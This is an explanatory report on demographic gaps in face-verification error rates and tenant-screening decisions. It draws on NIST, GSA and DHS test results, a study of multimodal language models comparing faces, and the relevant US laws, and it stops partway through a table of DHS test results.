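# Unequal error rates in automated identity checks and tenant screening, and whether the remedies work

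## How do automated identity checks and tenant screening reach a decision?

Remote identity proofing means establishing online that someone is who they claim to be, often by comparing a photographed identity document with a selfie. Government agencies and banks use it before opening an account or paying out money. Tenant screening means checking a rental applicant's past before offering a lease. A screening company compiles credit, eviction and criminal records into a tenant screening report, often adds a score or a recommendation, and sells it to the landlord. Both processes are mostly automated, and both sometimes reject people who should have passed.

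Automated identity checks and tenant screening have almost no technology in common, but both are sold in the same way. A vendor sells the product to an agency or a landlord, and the person affected by the result has no say in the purchase. Someone applying for unemployment benefit cannot choose a different vendor to check their selfie. A renter cannot choose the screening company either, even though landlords often pay for the report with the renter's application fee, according to *Consumer Snapshot*, a bulletin from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The renter can try another landlord, but that landlord may well use the same company.

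### From a photograph to a pass or a fail

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public description of an identity check. It was written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that also tests face recognition software. It sets requirements for federal agencies, which private organisations may also adopt. The guidelines allow applicants to complete the check on a video call with a trained agent, at an office, or on their own device with no employee involved.

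An automated identity check typically begins with the applicant entering a name, a date of birth, an address and a government number such as a Social Security number, then photographing a driving licence or passport. The software checks that the layout fits that type of document, looks for security features and signs of tampering, and compares the data in any barcode or machine-readable strip with the printed text. It also checks the applicant's details against an outside source, such as a state's motor vehicle records.

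The applicant then takes a selfie, and a liveness check looks for evidence that a living person is in front of the camera, not a printed photograph, a mask or a replayed video. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains how the software compares faces after this check. A neural network, which has usually not been trained on images of that person, turns each image into a list of numbers that encodes the identity of the face. The software compares the two lists to produce a similarity score, and the applicant passes if the score reaches a threshold that the operator set beforehand.

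An applicant has to pass every one of these steps, so the accuracy of the whole product differs from that of its face algorithm. A false rejection occurs when the product turns away a genuine person, whichever step failed. Under the guidelines, the face comparison may wrongly reject at most 1 genuine person in 100, and the document check at most 1 genuine document in 10. If a product sits exactly at both limits and the two kinds of failure are unrelated, about 89 in 100 genuine applicants (0.9 × 0.99) get through on one attempt, and ten of the eleven who fail do so before the software has compared any faces. For the liveness check, the biometric requirements cap successful impostor attacks at under 7 in 100 but do not limit how many live people it may refuse. Real products may do far better than these limits, but a figure of 99% accuracy for a face algorithm does not include failures at the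 document check.

For people whom the software rejects, Temoshok and colleagues require some means of redress and recommend, without requiring, a trained human referee.

### Where to put the threshold

Face verification, the one-to-one comparison central to the check, can make two kinds of error. A false match occurs when the software accepts two different people as the same person, and a false non-match occurs when it judges two images of one person to show different people. Each row below gives an invented score, on a scale from 0 to 100, for one comparison between a licence photograph and a selfie.

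| Who is in the two photographs | Score | Threshold 60 | Threshold 70 | Threshold 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 92 | match | match | match |
| Same person | 81 | match | match | match |
| Same person | 74 | match | match | **false non-match** |
| Same person | 63 | match | **false non-match** | **false non-match** |
| Different people | 76 | **false match** | **false match** | no match |
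| Different people | 66 | **false match** | no match | no match |
| Different people | 41 | no match | no match | no match |
| Different people | 28 | no match | no match | no match |

At a threshold of 60, all four genuine applicants pass, but so do two impostors. Raising it to 80 rejects every impostor and also two of the genuine applicants. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because one impostor scored 76, higher than two genuine applicants (74 and 63). A better algorithm would separate the scores of genuine applicants and impostors more clearly, whereas moving the threshold only changes which errors the operator accepts.

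The two error rates have different denominators. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that end in a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that end without one. NIST's guidelines permit 1 in 10,000 for the former and 1 in 100 for the latter. If 1,000 of 100,000 attempts came from impostors, software operating at those limits would reject about 990 genuine people and admit 0.1 impostors on average. This understates fraud, because an impostor who resembles the victim is more likely to match than a random stranger, and a programme under organised attack will see far more than 1,000 impostor attempts. The imbalance is still real, and Grother and colleagues note that where impostors hardly ever try, the false non-match rate is the only one that matters.

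Nearly all systems apply one fixed threshold to everyone, as NIST's guidelines require, but a uniform threshold can produce unequal errors. If an algorithm tends to rate photographs of different people in one group as more alike than photographs of different people in another, the first group will have more false matches. NIST's 2019 tests found gaps that often ranged from tenfold to more than a hundredfold. Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce false matches in the worst-affected group, but it would also reject more genuine applicants in every group. The guidelines instead limit the gap by requiring that no group's error rate be more than 25% worse than the rate for the whole population. If the overall false non-match rate is 0.006, for example, no group's may exceed 0.0075.

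Grother and colleagues describe a false non-match as an inconvenience to the user, who can usually fix it with a second attempt, and a false match as a security problem for the system's owner. That description suits a phone or an office door better than a check on someone whose rent depends on a benefit payment, particularly if the problem is an old licence photograph that will score just as badly the next time. A false match also harms the person whose identity the impostor used. The guidelines therefore require a notice to a validated address after each successful check, with instructions for reporting that the recipient did not take part.

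Owners probably set the threshold partly according to how each kind of error affects them. A false match causes the owner a fraud loss. With a false non-match, a bank loses a customer, but a benefits agency may lose nothing unless the rejected person complains.

### From an application to a lease

Tenant screening has no single rulebook, and its market is much more fragmented. The CFPB's *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* describes an industry of a few large firms and hundreds of small ones. It is based on public information about 17 companies, a sample that by its own account may not be representative. Even so, companies follow broadly similar steps.

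A renter fills in an application, usually pays a fee, and the landlord orders a report. Screening tools then assemble credit and criminal history, employment and income checks, and records of rent payments or evictions, according to *Rental Housing* (2025), a study by the US Government Accountability Office. Credit files include identifying details, but court records may contain little more than a name, so the screening company has to decide which court records belong to the applicant. *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening*, by the research and advocacy group Upturn, repeats an observation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that most companies appear to use fully automated matching without regular manual checks.

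Matching a record to a person also involves a threshold, although it may not be written down as a number. A company that requires the same name, date of birth and address will miss some of the applicant's records. Matching on name alone will attach strangers' records to people with common names. A false match in a face check lets the wrong person in, whereas a false match between a renter and a court record keeps the right person out. The landlord, who pays for the screening, is harmed only by missed records, which is consistent with the CFPB's view that screening companies were inclined to include negative information even when it might be inaccurate.

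Once the file is complete, the next step is to apply the landlord's filters. For example, a landlord might require income of three times the rent, a credit score above 620 and no eviction filing (a landlord's court case seeking eviction, whatever its outcome) in the past five years. *Response to Tenant Screening RFI* (2023), by CDIA, the reporting companies' trade association, describes recommendations that result from applying the client's own criteria to a tool or score. On this account, the company only applies rules that the landlord sets.

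That account fits a filter better than a predictive score. GAO reports that some tools use machine learning on past applicants' data to predict how reliable a new applicant will be. With these tools, the company rather than the landlord chooses the factors and their weights. Advocacy groups told GAO that such a tool may give the owner a recommendation without disclosing the data or weights behind it. The housing magazine Shelterforce (2025) likewise describes many products that return only a score or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

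The landlord still makes the decision, at least formally. *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), a survey of landlords by the advocacy group TechEquity, found that almost two-thirds had received reports containing some AI-generated score or recommendation, and that landlords often relied more on the score than on the background report that came with it. Some of these scores may not be AI-generated, since a landlord may have no way to tell a machine-learning model from a simple points table. Relying on the score is worrying either way, because a single number doesn't show whether one of the records behind it belongs to somebody else.

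### Wrong records, weak predictors and unequal rules

Public argument about tenant screening tends to run together three complaints that have different cures.

One problem is that a tenant screening report can list the wrong records, such as an eviction case against another person with the same name or a case that a court has sealed. Whether the report is wrong is a question of fact, and correcting it would fix the problem.

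Another problem is that a landlord can learn very little from an accurate record. A renter with an old, correctly reported credit card debt may never have missed a month's rent. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued in comments to federal regulators that credit data, criminal records and eviction records are all unreliable criteria for choosing tenants (CDT 2023). Industry associations, however, told GAO that payment and credit history may help owners find applicants with a lower risk of nonpayment. Past rent payments are the most direct evidence, but industry estimates cited by the CFPB suggest that records of them cover between 1.7% and 2.3% of US renters. Other records may still be useful, but showing that requires studies comparing scores with what tenants later did, and the CFPB described the information in tenant screening reports as largely unvalidated.

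The remaining complaint is that a rule can have unequal effects even when the records are accurate. Suppose every record is correct and a landlord rejects anyone with an eviction filing. If Black and Hispanic renters are overrepresented in housing court, as advocates told GAO, the rule will exclude them disproportionately. The rule might even predict missed rent fairly well, but people still dispute whether its value to the landlord justifies its effect.

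Errors are easier to identify in face verification than in tenant screening. An applicant either is or is not the person on the licence, so the software makes an error whenever it rejects a genuine applicant, and if it rejects genuine applicants from one group more often than those from another, its error rates are unequal. In tenant screening, the landlord never learns whether a rejected applicant would have paid the rent. An individual renter can show that a record is false, but it is nearly impossible for them to show that a prediction was wrong.

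### The two main federal laws

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) deals chiefly with wrong records. It treats tenant screening reports as consumer reports and places duties on both the screening company and the landlord. According to GAO's summary, the company must follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of its reports, but this does not guarantee that each report is right. Under *15 USC 1681m*, a landlord who denies someone or offers worse terms because of a report must send an adverse action notice, even if the report was only part of the reason. The notice must give the reporting company's name, address and telephone number. The renter can then file a dispute, which is a formal request that the company investigate and correct an item. The CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission share enforcement. These duties do not require a landlord to ignore an accurate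 record because it predicts little.

The Fair Housing Act (FHA) prohibits discrimination in renting, selling or financing homes on grounds of race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, familial status or disability. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) investigates complaints, and the Department of Justice can take cases to federal court. Since 2013, a HUD regulation has codified the reading that the FHA covers unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. A neutral-looking practice can therefore be unlawful without proof of intent if it has a disproportionate effect on a protected group, known as a disparate impact. Broadly, the challenger shows the effect, the defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate interest, and the challenger can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory way of serving it. A rule that barely predicts missed rent is hard to justify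 at the second step by the need to avoid missed rent. HUD (2026) proposed in January to remove the regulation and leave the interpretation of disparate impact to the courts, and in August it still described the removal as a proposal.

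## How much do face verification error rates differ between groups?

Face verification software makes two kinds of error, both more often for some groups than for others. False matches let an impostor pass as somebody else, and false non-matches turn away the right person, which can keep them from opening an account or claiming a benefit. In NIST's 2019 tests, false match rates differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor below 3.

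### The 2019 tests

Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four collections that US agencies were already using: police mugshots, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers at border crossings. The border pictures had by far the worst quality, because border staff have little time and little control over the surroundings.

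The records listed everyone's age and sex, but only the mugshot records listed race. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable proxy for race.

Much of the earlier argument about biased face recognition relied on two studies of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. That software did poorly on Black women, but it does not compare faces, so the studies could not show whether face verification had the same problem. The 2019 tests measured face comparison directly, and the differences between groups depended on both the type of error and the photographs.

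| Error | Photographs | Pattern across most algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| False match | Immigration portraits | Highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia; lowest for Eastern Europeans |
| False match | US mugshots | Highest for American Indians; elevated for African Americans and Asians |
| False non-match | US mugshots | Higher for Asians and American Indians; lowest for Black people |
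| False non-match | Border crossings | Higher for people from Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people |
| False non-match | Immigration portraits | Too few errors to measure the gaps well |

Women's false match rates were two to five times men's with most algorithms and in most photo sets, and rates were also higher for the oldest adults and the youngest children. False non-match rates were often higher for women and younger people, but there were so many exceptions that Grother and colleagues declined to generalize.

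They also declined to average across algorithms, comparing this to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. An operator normally uses a single algorithm, and its gaps between groups may be far larger or smaller than is typical.

### Why the false match gaps are so wide

When the same threshold applies to everyone, a group will have more false matches if photos of two different people in that group tend to get higher similarity scores. A modest difference in typical scores can produce a very large difference in error rates.

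Suppose that scores for pairs of strangers in group A follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the operator sets the threshold at 60. The threshold is four standard deviations above the mean, so about 1 pair in 32,000 will reach it. Scores for pairs of strangers in group B have the same spread but a mean of 30, so the threshold is only three standard deviations above the mean. About 1 pair in 740 will reach it, which makes false matches 43 times as common as in group A.

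The ratio also tends to be larger at stricter thresholds. At a threshold of 50, the same two groups would have false match rates of about 1 in 740 and 1 in 44, a 17-fold difference. Raising the threshold to 60 reduces false matches in both groups but increases the ratio.

If the software gives higher scores to all pairs of faces from a group, including two photographs of the same person, it will accept more impostors but reject fewer genuine applicants from that group. Grother and colleagues cite a study from the Florida Institute of Technology that found this pattern in mugshots, with more false matches and fewer false non-matches for African Americans than for white people.

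Researchers can miss the gap in false match rates if they set a separate threshold for each group to equalise those rates and then compare only false non-match rates. Grother and colleagues criticise most academic studies for doing this, since nearly all real systems use one threshold for everyone.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the web page with the agency's current results, lists under-representation in training images as one possible cause of the shifts in scores. An algorithm trained on few faces from a group learns less about how to tell its members apart. The best evidence in the 2019 tests is that a number of algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. If East Asian faces were inherently harder to tell apart, these algorithms should have had the same trouble as the rest. But a developer's location is only a proxy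 for the training data, and Grother and colleagues did not retrain any algorithm or try to establish causes.

The reversal has lasted. In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed that an algorithm submitted by the Chinese company CloudWalk in December 2020 had low false match rates on Chinese faces, but its rate for the worst-affected group on the same chart was still about 1 in 150. Training on one population evidently does not fix errors on others.

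### Why false rejections depend on the photograph

A false non-match, by contrast, happens when two pictures of one person look too different, because the person has changed or one of the pictures is poor. NIST gives two examples of how poor photography can create a gap between groups. A camera may under-expose dark skin or over-expose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height will photograph very tall and very short people at an angle.

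Differences in lighting and equipment probably explain why Black people had the lowest false non-match rates in mugshots while people from Africa and the Caribbean had elevated rates at the border. Police take mugshots with equipment and lighting meant to give good images across races, which border staff do not have. The populations also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of photo conditions, and Grother and colleagues warn that the mugshot result might reflect the time between photographs instead of race. Selfies probably resemble border photos more than mugshots, since nobody controls the lighting in an applicant's home.

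The time between photographs affects accuracy most for young people. Grother reported on searches of 1.6 million border photographs with a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, a US face recognition company. When the earlier photograph was from a person's early teens and the later one was taken ten years afterwards, the search missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men. Searching a large database is harder than comparing two photographs, so these are not verification rates, but a young adult whose document carries a teenage photograph faces the same difficulty. Accuracy was highest between the ages of 30 and 60, and some other algorithms did much better.

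For someone trying to pass an identity check, the overall error rate can matter more than the ratio between groups. In 2019 the false non-match rate ranged from below 0.5% to above 10%, depending on the algorithm. If one group's rate is three times another's, an accurate algorithm might have rates of 0.2% and 0.6%, a difference of 4 rejections per 1,000 people. A poor one might have rates of 4% and 12%, a difference of 80 per 1,000. Better software and photographs shrink the absolute gap even if the ratio stays the same.

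### The most accurate algorithms today

NIST has continued the one-to-one tests since 2019 and publishes new results every few months. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes the March 2026 edition, which covered more than 350 algorithms. The most accurate included algorithms from QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, CloudWalk and Innovatrics. Algorithms in the middle of the field were also fairly accurate. One that ranked 112th on border photographs had a false non-match rate of 1.08% at a false match rate of one in a million, which is a hundred times stricter than NIST's identity guidelines require.

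NIST sorts people into 50 groups by sex, five age bands and five regions of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. It then measures each group's false match rate on pairs of good-quality frontal portraits of two people from that group.

Grother gave rates under these conditions for an algorithm that the Slovak company Innovatrics submitted in 2023. It falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, Kenyan women aged 20 or under about once in 200, and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. The rate for the Nigerian women was more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men.

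Even the Polish men's rate is about twice the overall rate, probably because the overall rate also counts pairs who differ in sex, age or origin, and such pairs almost never match. For young men from different continents, many of the rates on Grother's chart are around one in a million or lower. Grother and colleagues had already noted, in a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, that pairing impostors with people of the same age, sex and race raised the false match rate a hundredfold over random pairing. An overall false match rate can therefore make a product look much safer than it is against an impostor who resembles the victim.

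The table below compares nine of the 25 most accurate one-to-one algorithms as of June 2024. The figures are NIST's, but they come from *A Critical Choice*, in which Paravision compares itself with its competitors on a measure where it ranks first. The last column gives the overall false non-match rate, to show how the algorithms rank on ordinary accuracy.

| Algorithm | Worst group | False match rate in that group | Multiple of the overall rate | False non-match rate, everyone |
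|---|---|---|---|---|
| paravision_013 | Eastern European males, 12–20 | 1 in 1,160 | 29 | 0.19% |
| toshiba_008 | West African women, 65+ | 1 in 228 | 146 | 0.17% |
| stcon_003 | West African women, 65+ | 1 in 197 | 169 | 0.17% |
| cloudwalk_mt_007 | West African women, 65+ | 1 in 141 | 237 | 0.15% |
| qazsmartvisionai_000 | West African women, 65+ | 1 in 78 | 427 | 0.15% |
| viante_000 | West African women, 65+ | 1 in 73 | 455 | 0.16% |
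| idemia_010 | West African women, 65+ | 1 in 69 | 483 | 0.17% |
| recognito_001 | West African women, 65+ | 1 in 53 | 626 | 0.13% |
| intema_001 | West African women, 65+ | 1 in 48 | 690 | 0.15% |

All these multiples far exceed the 25% margin in NIST's identity guidelines, although an auditor would get smaller multiples by calculating the overall rate from same-group pairs alone.

Across all 25 algorithms, the false non-match rates lie between 0.13% and 0.19%, but the false match rates for the worst group differ by a factor of 24. A buyer who chose by ordinary accuracy would learn almost nothing about the worst-group rate. For example, recognito_001 is the most accurate of the 25 by the usual measure but has the third-highest worst-group rate. Grother and colleagues pointed to a likely cause in 2019: developers' main incentive in NIST's tests is to reduce false non-matches for everyone,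 and they gain much less from equalizing false match rates.

Older West African women are the worst-affected group for 24 of the 25 algorithms, whether the developer is Chinese, Japanese, American or European. A shortage of such faces in training data everywhere could explain this, though nobody has shown it. The exception, Paravision's algorithm, has a false match rate of at most 1 in 1,160 in every one of the 50 groups, so high rates for older West African women are avoidable. Its false non-match rate is only 0.06 percentage points higher than the best in the table, or about 6 extra rejections per 10,000 genuine comparisons.

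### Reducing fifty rates to one number

NIST publishes summary measures because fifty error rates per algorithm are hard to compare. Patrick Grother described these measures in a 2022 report, NISTIR 8429. Four groups with false match rates of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in 100,000 can illustrate each one.

The four groups have error rates of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in 100,000. The simplest summary is the worst rate divided by the best, which is 8. Dividing the worst rate by the geometric mean (the fourth root of the four rates' product, or 2.83 in 100,000) gives 2.83. Dividing it by the ordinary average, 3.75 in 100,000, gives 2.13. A company could therefore truthfully report that its worst-served group has eight times the error rate of the best-served one, or about twice the average.

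The worst-to-best ratio is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the group with the lowest error rate. Suppose the best group's rate falls from 1 in 100,000 to 0.1 in 100,000 and nothing else changes. The worst-to-best ratio rises from 8 to 80, although nobody is worse off. The ratio to the geometric mean rises from 2.83 to 5.03, and the ratio to the ordinary average rises only from 2.13 to 2.27. If the best group has no false matches at all, the first two ratios have no finite value. Paravision reports a best-group rate of zero for three of the 25 algorithms, including its own. A zero means only that no false match turned up in NIST's sample, which is weaker than Paravision's reading that the group "has no errors whatsoever".

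NIST also publishes two measures that use every group. One averages how far each group's error rate lies from the geometric mean on a logarithmic scale. For the four groups it is 0.30, meaning that a typical group's rate differs from the geometric mean by a factor of two. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all groups have the same error rate and approaches 1 when one group has all the errors. The standard formula gives 0.38 for these four groups. Because the coefficient measures only inequality, an algorithm with high error rates can still score well if those rates are similar across groups. According to Paravision, the algorithm with the lowest Gini coefficient on NIST's list had significantly higher error rates overall than Paravision's own.

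NIST measures false non-matches by comparing medium-quality airport entry photographs with good reference portraits, at a threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 0.00001. The summary reports results only by region of birth, so it does not show whether, for example, older women within a region fail to match more often than young men.

Because fairness can be measured in many ways, a claim that an algorithm is fair needs checking. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports that in 2022 the French company Idemia announced near-identical false match rates across groups and described its algorithm as more than twice as fair as its 20 most accurate competitors. The next version, idemia_010, appears in the table above with a worst-group rate of 1 in 69. This doesn't refute the announcement, since the versions differ, but an algorithm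 can be the fairest of an unequal set and still have a very large gap between groups.

### When a general-purpose model compares the faces

The algorithms discussed so far process only faces. A developer could instead show two photographs to a multimodal language model, a general model that accepts images as well as text, and ask whether they show the same person. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, tested nine open models by asking each to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that two faces belonged to one person. They treated the rating as a similarity score, and dropped one model because it only ever gave two different ratings.

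The study measured accuracy by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal. Random guessing gives 50%. The best of the nine models was FaceLLM-8B, the only one with specialised training on faces. Its equal error rate was 5.1% on a benchmark with about 20 images or video frames per person, but 29.5% on a second benchmark with fewer than four images per person, where the best general-purpose model had a rate of 34.4%. The second benchmark is closer to a real identity check, which usually compares one document photograph with one selfie.

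The group with the highest equal error rate depended on the benchmark. On the first, it was white people in five of the eight remaining models, the opposite of the usual finding for dedicated algorithms. On the second, it was the African group in all eight. FaceLLM-8B had an error rate of 35.3% for that group and 21.2% for the Asian group. The figures that Öztürk and colleagues give imply that, with one threshold for everyone, FaceLLM-8B accepted about 13% of impostor pairs in the group with the lowest false match rate and about 60% in the group with the highest.

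Ovis1.5 had the best fairness score on the second benchmark, with a Gini coefficient of 0.02, but its equal error rate was 49%. For every group, it failed to tell whether two images showed the same person, so its error rates were almost equal across groups.

The ratios also grew as the threshold became stricter, as expected from the bell curves. On the first benchmark, FaceLLM-8B's worst-to-best ratio between ethnic groups was 1.6 at a false match rate of 10% and 4.9 at 1%. At 0.1%, one group had almost no false matches and the ratio became infinite. Dedicated algorithms work at far stricter settings still, so lower ratios for language models don't show that they are fairer.

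The models in this benchmark are small, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about much larger models. Öztürk and colleagues also tried only one wording of the question. Still, the results show that a developer cannot assume that NIST's findings on dedicated algorithms, including which groups are worst affected, apply to a general model.

### Are the rates too small to matter?

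The industry's main reply to the 2019 results was that even a hundredfold difference between groups is small in absolute terms when both error rates are tiny. Security Industry Association (2020) pointed out that only 4 of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any demographic group in NIST's mugshot tests. The argument is weaker for the worst-affected groups in NIST's newer tests, where 12 of the 25 most accurate algorithms in June 2024 had a false match rate above 1% for at least one group. However, the two counts use different photographs and thresholds, and the newer tests separate people by age as well as race and sex. A high rate among older women can be hidden by the average for all women.

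The harm from a false match rate of 1% or 2% depends on who the impostors are. If a fraudster uses a random accomplice to take a selfie against a random stolen licence, the overall rate of about 1 in 33,000 is a fair guide, and the industry is right. But organised fraudsters can choose accomplices who resemble the people whose documents they steal. If a group stole the documents of older West African women and recruited other older West African women to take the selfies, about 21 in 1,000 attempts would pass the face comparison with intema_001, and about 1 at most with paravision_013. At the overall rate, we would expect 0.03. A liveness check would not stop them, since each impostor is a living person in front of the camera. More could pass in practice, because NIST's identity guidelines allow a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, about three times looser than the setting in the table.

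This kind of fraud may well be rare, and no figures here establish how often it happens. But the average does not show how large the risk is to a particular group.

The reply is stronger for false non-matches. At the rates in the table, a product that made no other errors would wrongly reject 1,300 to 1,900 of every million genuine applicants on a first attempt. Even a threefold gap between groups would then be a difference of a few people per thousand. These rates assume a current algorithm and decent photographs.

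The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* offers a second reply, arguing that higher overall accuracy means smaller differences between groups. Grother and colleagues made a similar observation in 2019, and it is plausible across the whole field, from very poor algorithms to very good ones. But it fails for false matches among the 25 best algorithms in 2024, as recognito_001 shows. The association also cites six suppliers with undetectable differences in false positives. Those results come from one-to-many searches, where the algorithm can use the rest of the database to adjust its scores. Face verification compares only two pictures, so the algorithm can't make that adjustment.

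Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report* says a trade group conceded that the worst algorithms have significant gaps, but also argued that neither government nor industry would use such poor ones. That assumes operators keep their software up to date. Grother lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk, and gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, which two algorithms from 2014 fail to match but two from 2024 and 2025 match easily.

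## What happens when people verify their identity on their own phones?

Outdated software is only one reason an identity check can do worse in use than the best algorithms do in NIST's tests. NIST runs the algorithms on stored photographs. This lets its researchers test every algorithm on the same images and compare millions of pairs, but nobody in the test has to hold a phone steady over a driving licence or find a room with decent light. The international standard for biometric testing calls this a technology evaluation. In a scenario evaluation, live people try to use a complete product in a simulated application, and the attempt can fail at any step.

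The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's Login.gov sign-in service, worked with Clarkson University on a scenario evaluation of remote identity proofing. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) reported the preliminary results in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*.

### Five products and 3,991 people

GSA recruited volunteers between August 2023 and April 2024 through community outreach, social media and survey panels, and 3,991 of them finished. They reported their own race, gender and age, and picked their skin tone from a chart of ten shades, which the researchers merged into three bands. Each participant then used their own phone, wherever they were, to photograph an identity card and take a selfie. They did this once for each of five commercial products, in random order.

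The researchers reviewed every submission by hand to confirm it was genuine. They also slipped in known fraudulent attempts, which they left out of the results, so that no vendor could do well just by tuning its product towards honest users. Participants never learned whether a product had passed them, so they had no reason to retake a bad photograph. The rates below are therefore probably close to first-attempt rates, and a service that allows retries might reject fewer people.

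The vendors appear under animal names. Fatima and colleagues treated a group's rate as equal to the product's overall rate if the difference was within the margin, which is given in percentage points.

| Product | False rejection rate | Margin | Range treated as equal | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | 6.0–15.0% | none |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | 6.4–22.2% | none |
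| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants (rejected less) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | 10.3–21.3% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones (rejected more) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | 44.9–61.3% | none |

(The paper gives Hedgehog's upper limit as 63.1%, evidently a misprint, since 53.1 plus 8.2 is 61.3.)

Even the best product rejected about one genuine person in ten. That is roughly what NIST's identity guidelines would allow from a product that only just met both of their limits, and more than fifty times the rate at which the leading face algorithms reject genuine pairs in NIST's tests. Most of that difference must come from the photographs, the other steps or weaker algorithms. Because the study counted all rejections together, whichever step caused them, its results don't show how much each contributed or why Dingo rejected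 Black participants more often. The face comparison or the liveness check may have failed them, or the camera may have under-exposed their selfies.

### How the margin works, and what it can hide

Rejection rates for different groups in a sample will always differ a little by chance, so the researchers used a bootstrap, which estimates chance variation by resampling the data, to decide which differences to take seriously. For each product, they drew a new sample of the same size from their participants, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and recalculated the rejection rate of all 13 groups (five by race, two by gender, three by age and three by skin tone). They recorded the largest change in any group's rate, repeated this 1,000 times, and set the margin for chance variation at a size that the largest change very rarely exceeded.

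Using the largest change guards against false alarms. Testing 13 unrelated groups one by one at the usual 5% level would have had nearly a 50% chance of flagging a product that performed equally well for every group. The drawback is that rates vary most in small groups, so the smallest groups set the margin for everyone else. The darkest skin band, for example, had only 576 participants.

"Equitable" therefore means that the study could not distinguish a group's rate from the overall rate. Marmot could have rejected 7% of one group and 14% of another and still qualified. Badger could have rejected 7% and 22%, a threefold gap. Most of the gaps in false non-match rates that NIST found in 2019 were smaller than that, so the study could easily miss a gap of the size one would expect. This standard is also looser than the 25% margin that NIST's guidelines set for face matching, since a 14% rejection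 rate for one group would be a third above Marmot's average.

The margins seem to have hidden some differences between groups. Fatima and colleagues note that Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger all had rejection rates close to the upper limit for people with the darkest skin. Including Dingo, four of the five products tended to reject this group more often. The four results are not independent, because the same 576 or so people used every product, and poor lighting or older phones could have affected all of their attempts. Whatever the cause, applicants in this group would still be rejected more often.

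Hedgehog rejects more than half of all users, but none of its groups fell outside the margin, so a buyer who checked only whether it treated groups alike would find no problem. The study also leaves out how well the products stopped fraud. A product that accepted every applicant would have a false rejection rate of zero, so Marmot may be the best of the five or only the most lenient.

The figures may also be too low because they exclude people who gave up partway. Fatima and colleagues suspect that those people were less comfortable with the technology. In defence of the products, they point out that the alternatives are either less convenient, such as enrolling in person, or easier to defraud, such as asking for a name, birth date and Social Security number.

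### Did GSA test the right companies?

Jay Meier, an executive at the face biometrics company FaceTec, complained that GSA had tested integrators and left out the companies that develop face-matching software, according to Biometric Update's *GSA biometrics evaluation raises scope and purpose questions ahead of pilot*. Integrators assemble an identity check from parts and often buy the matching software from other companies. An integrator may have bought poor software, so its failures are weak evidence of what good software can do.

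That objection is fair when someone cites the study as evidence about face recognition in general. It is a weak criticism of the study itself, because agencies and banks buy finished products and applicants have to use whatever those products contain. Three of the five products also used algorithms that NIST had tested. Meier also claims that 3D face systems, which FaceTec sells, show no bias, but that claim would need a separate test.

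A more serious drawback for buyers is that the results are anonymous, so an agency choosing a vendor cannot tell which one is Hedgehog. A privacy assessment that GSA published for the study lists six companies from which the five must have come: TransUnion, Socure, Jumio, LexisNexis, Incode and red violet.

Government Executive (2023) reported that GSA's peer-reviewed results would come out in 2024. At the end of recruitment, GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* gave 2025 as the date and said that researchers would work out which step rejected the most people and whether owners of newer or more expensive phones did better. Those results do not appear to have come out. In April 2026, SAIC (2026), a contractor whose scientists work on the Homeland Security tests, was still citing the 2024 preprint, and the National Science Foundation's repository has the same preliminary version of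 the study by Fatima and colleagues. GSA rescinded its diversity and equity plans in January 2025, which might explain the delay, but that is a guess.

### The same steps, tested one at a time

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has come closer to showing where identity checks fail. At a test centre in Maryland, its researchers separately tested the document check, the selfie match and the liveness check in 2023–24 and again in 2025. The trials used real identity cards, ordinary smartphones and paid volunteers, but did not test complete products. DHS set minimum standards for the 2025 round.

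| Step | 2023–24 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | 12 systems; detailed results withheld | 7 systems; 4 rejected too many genuine cards |
| Selfie match | 16 systems; 9 had a false non-match rate below 1% | 16 systems; 10 met every minimum standard |
| Liveness, active | 6 systems; the median passed 85% of live people | 6 systems; 2 met the standard for passing live people |
| Liveness, passive | 15 systems; the median passed everyone | 12 systems; 8 met the standard for passing live people |

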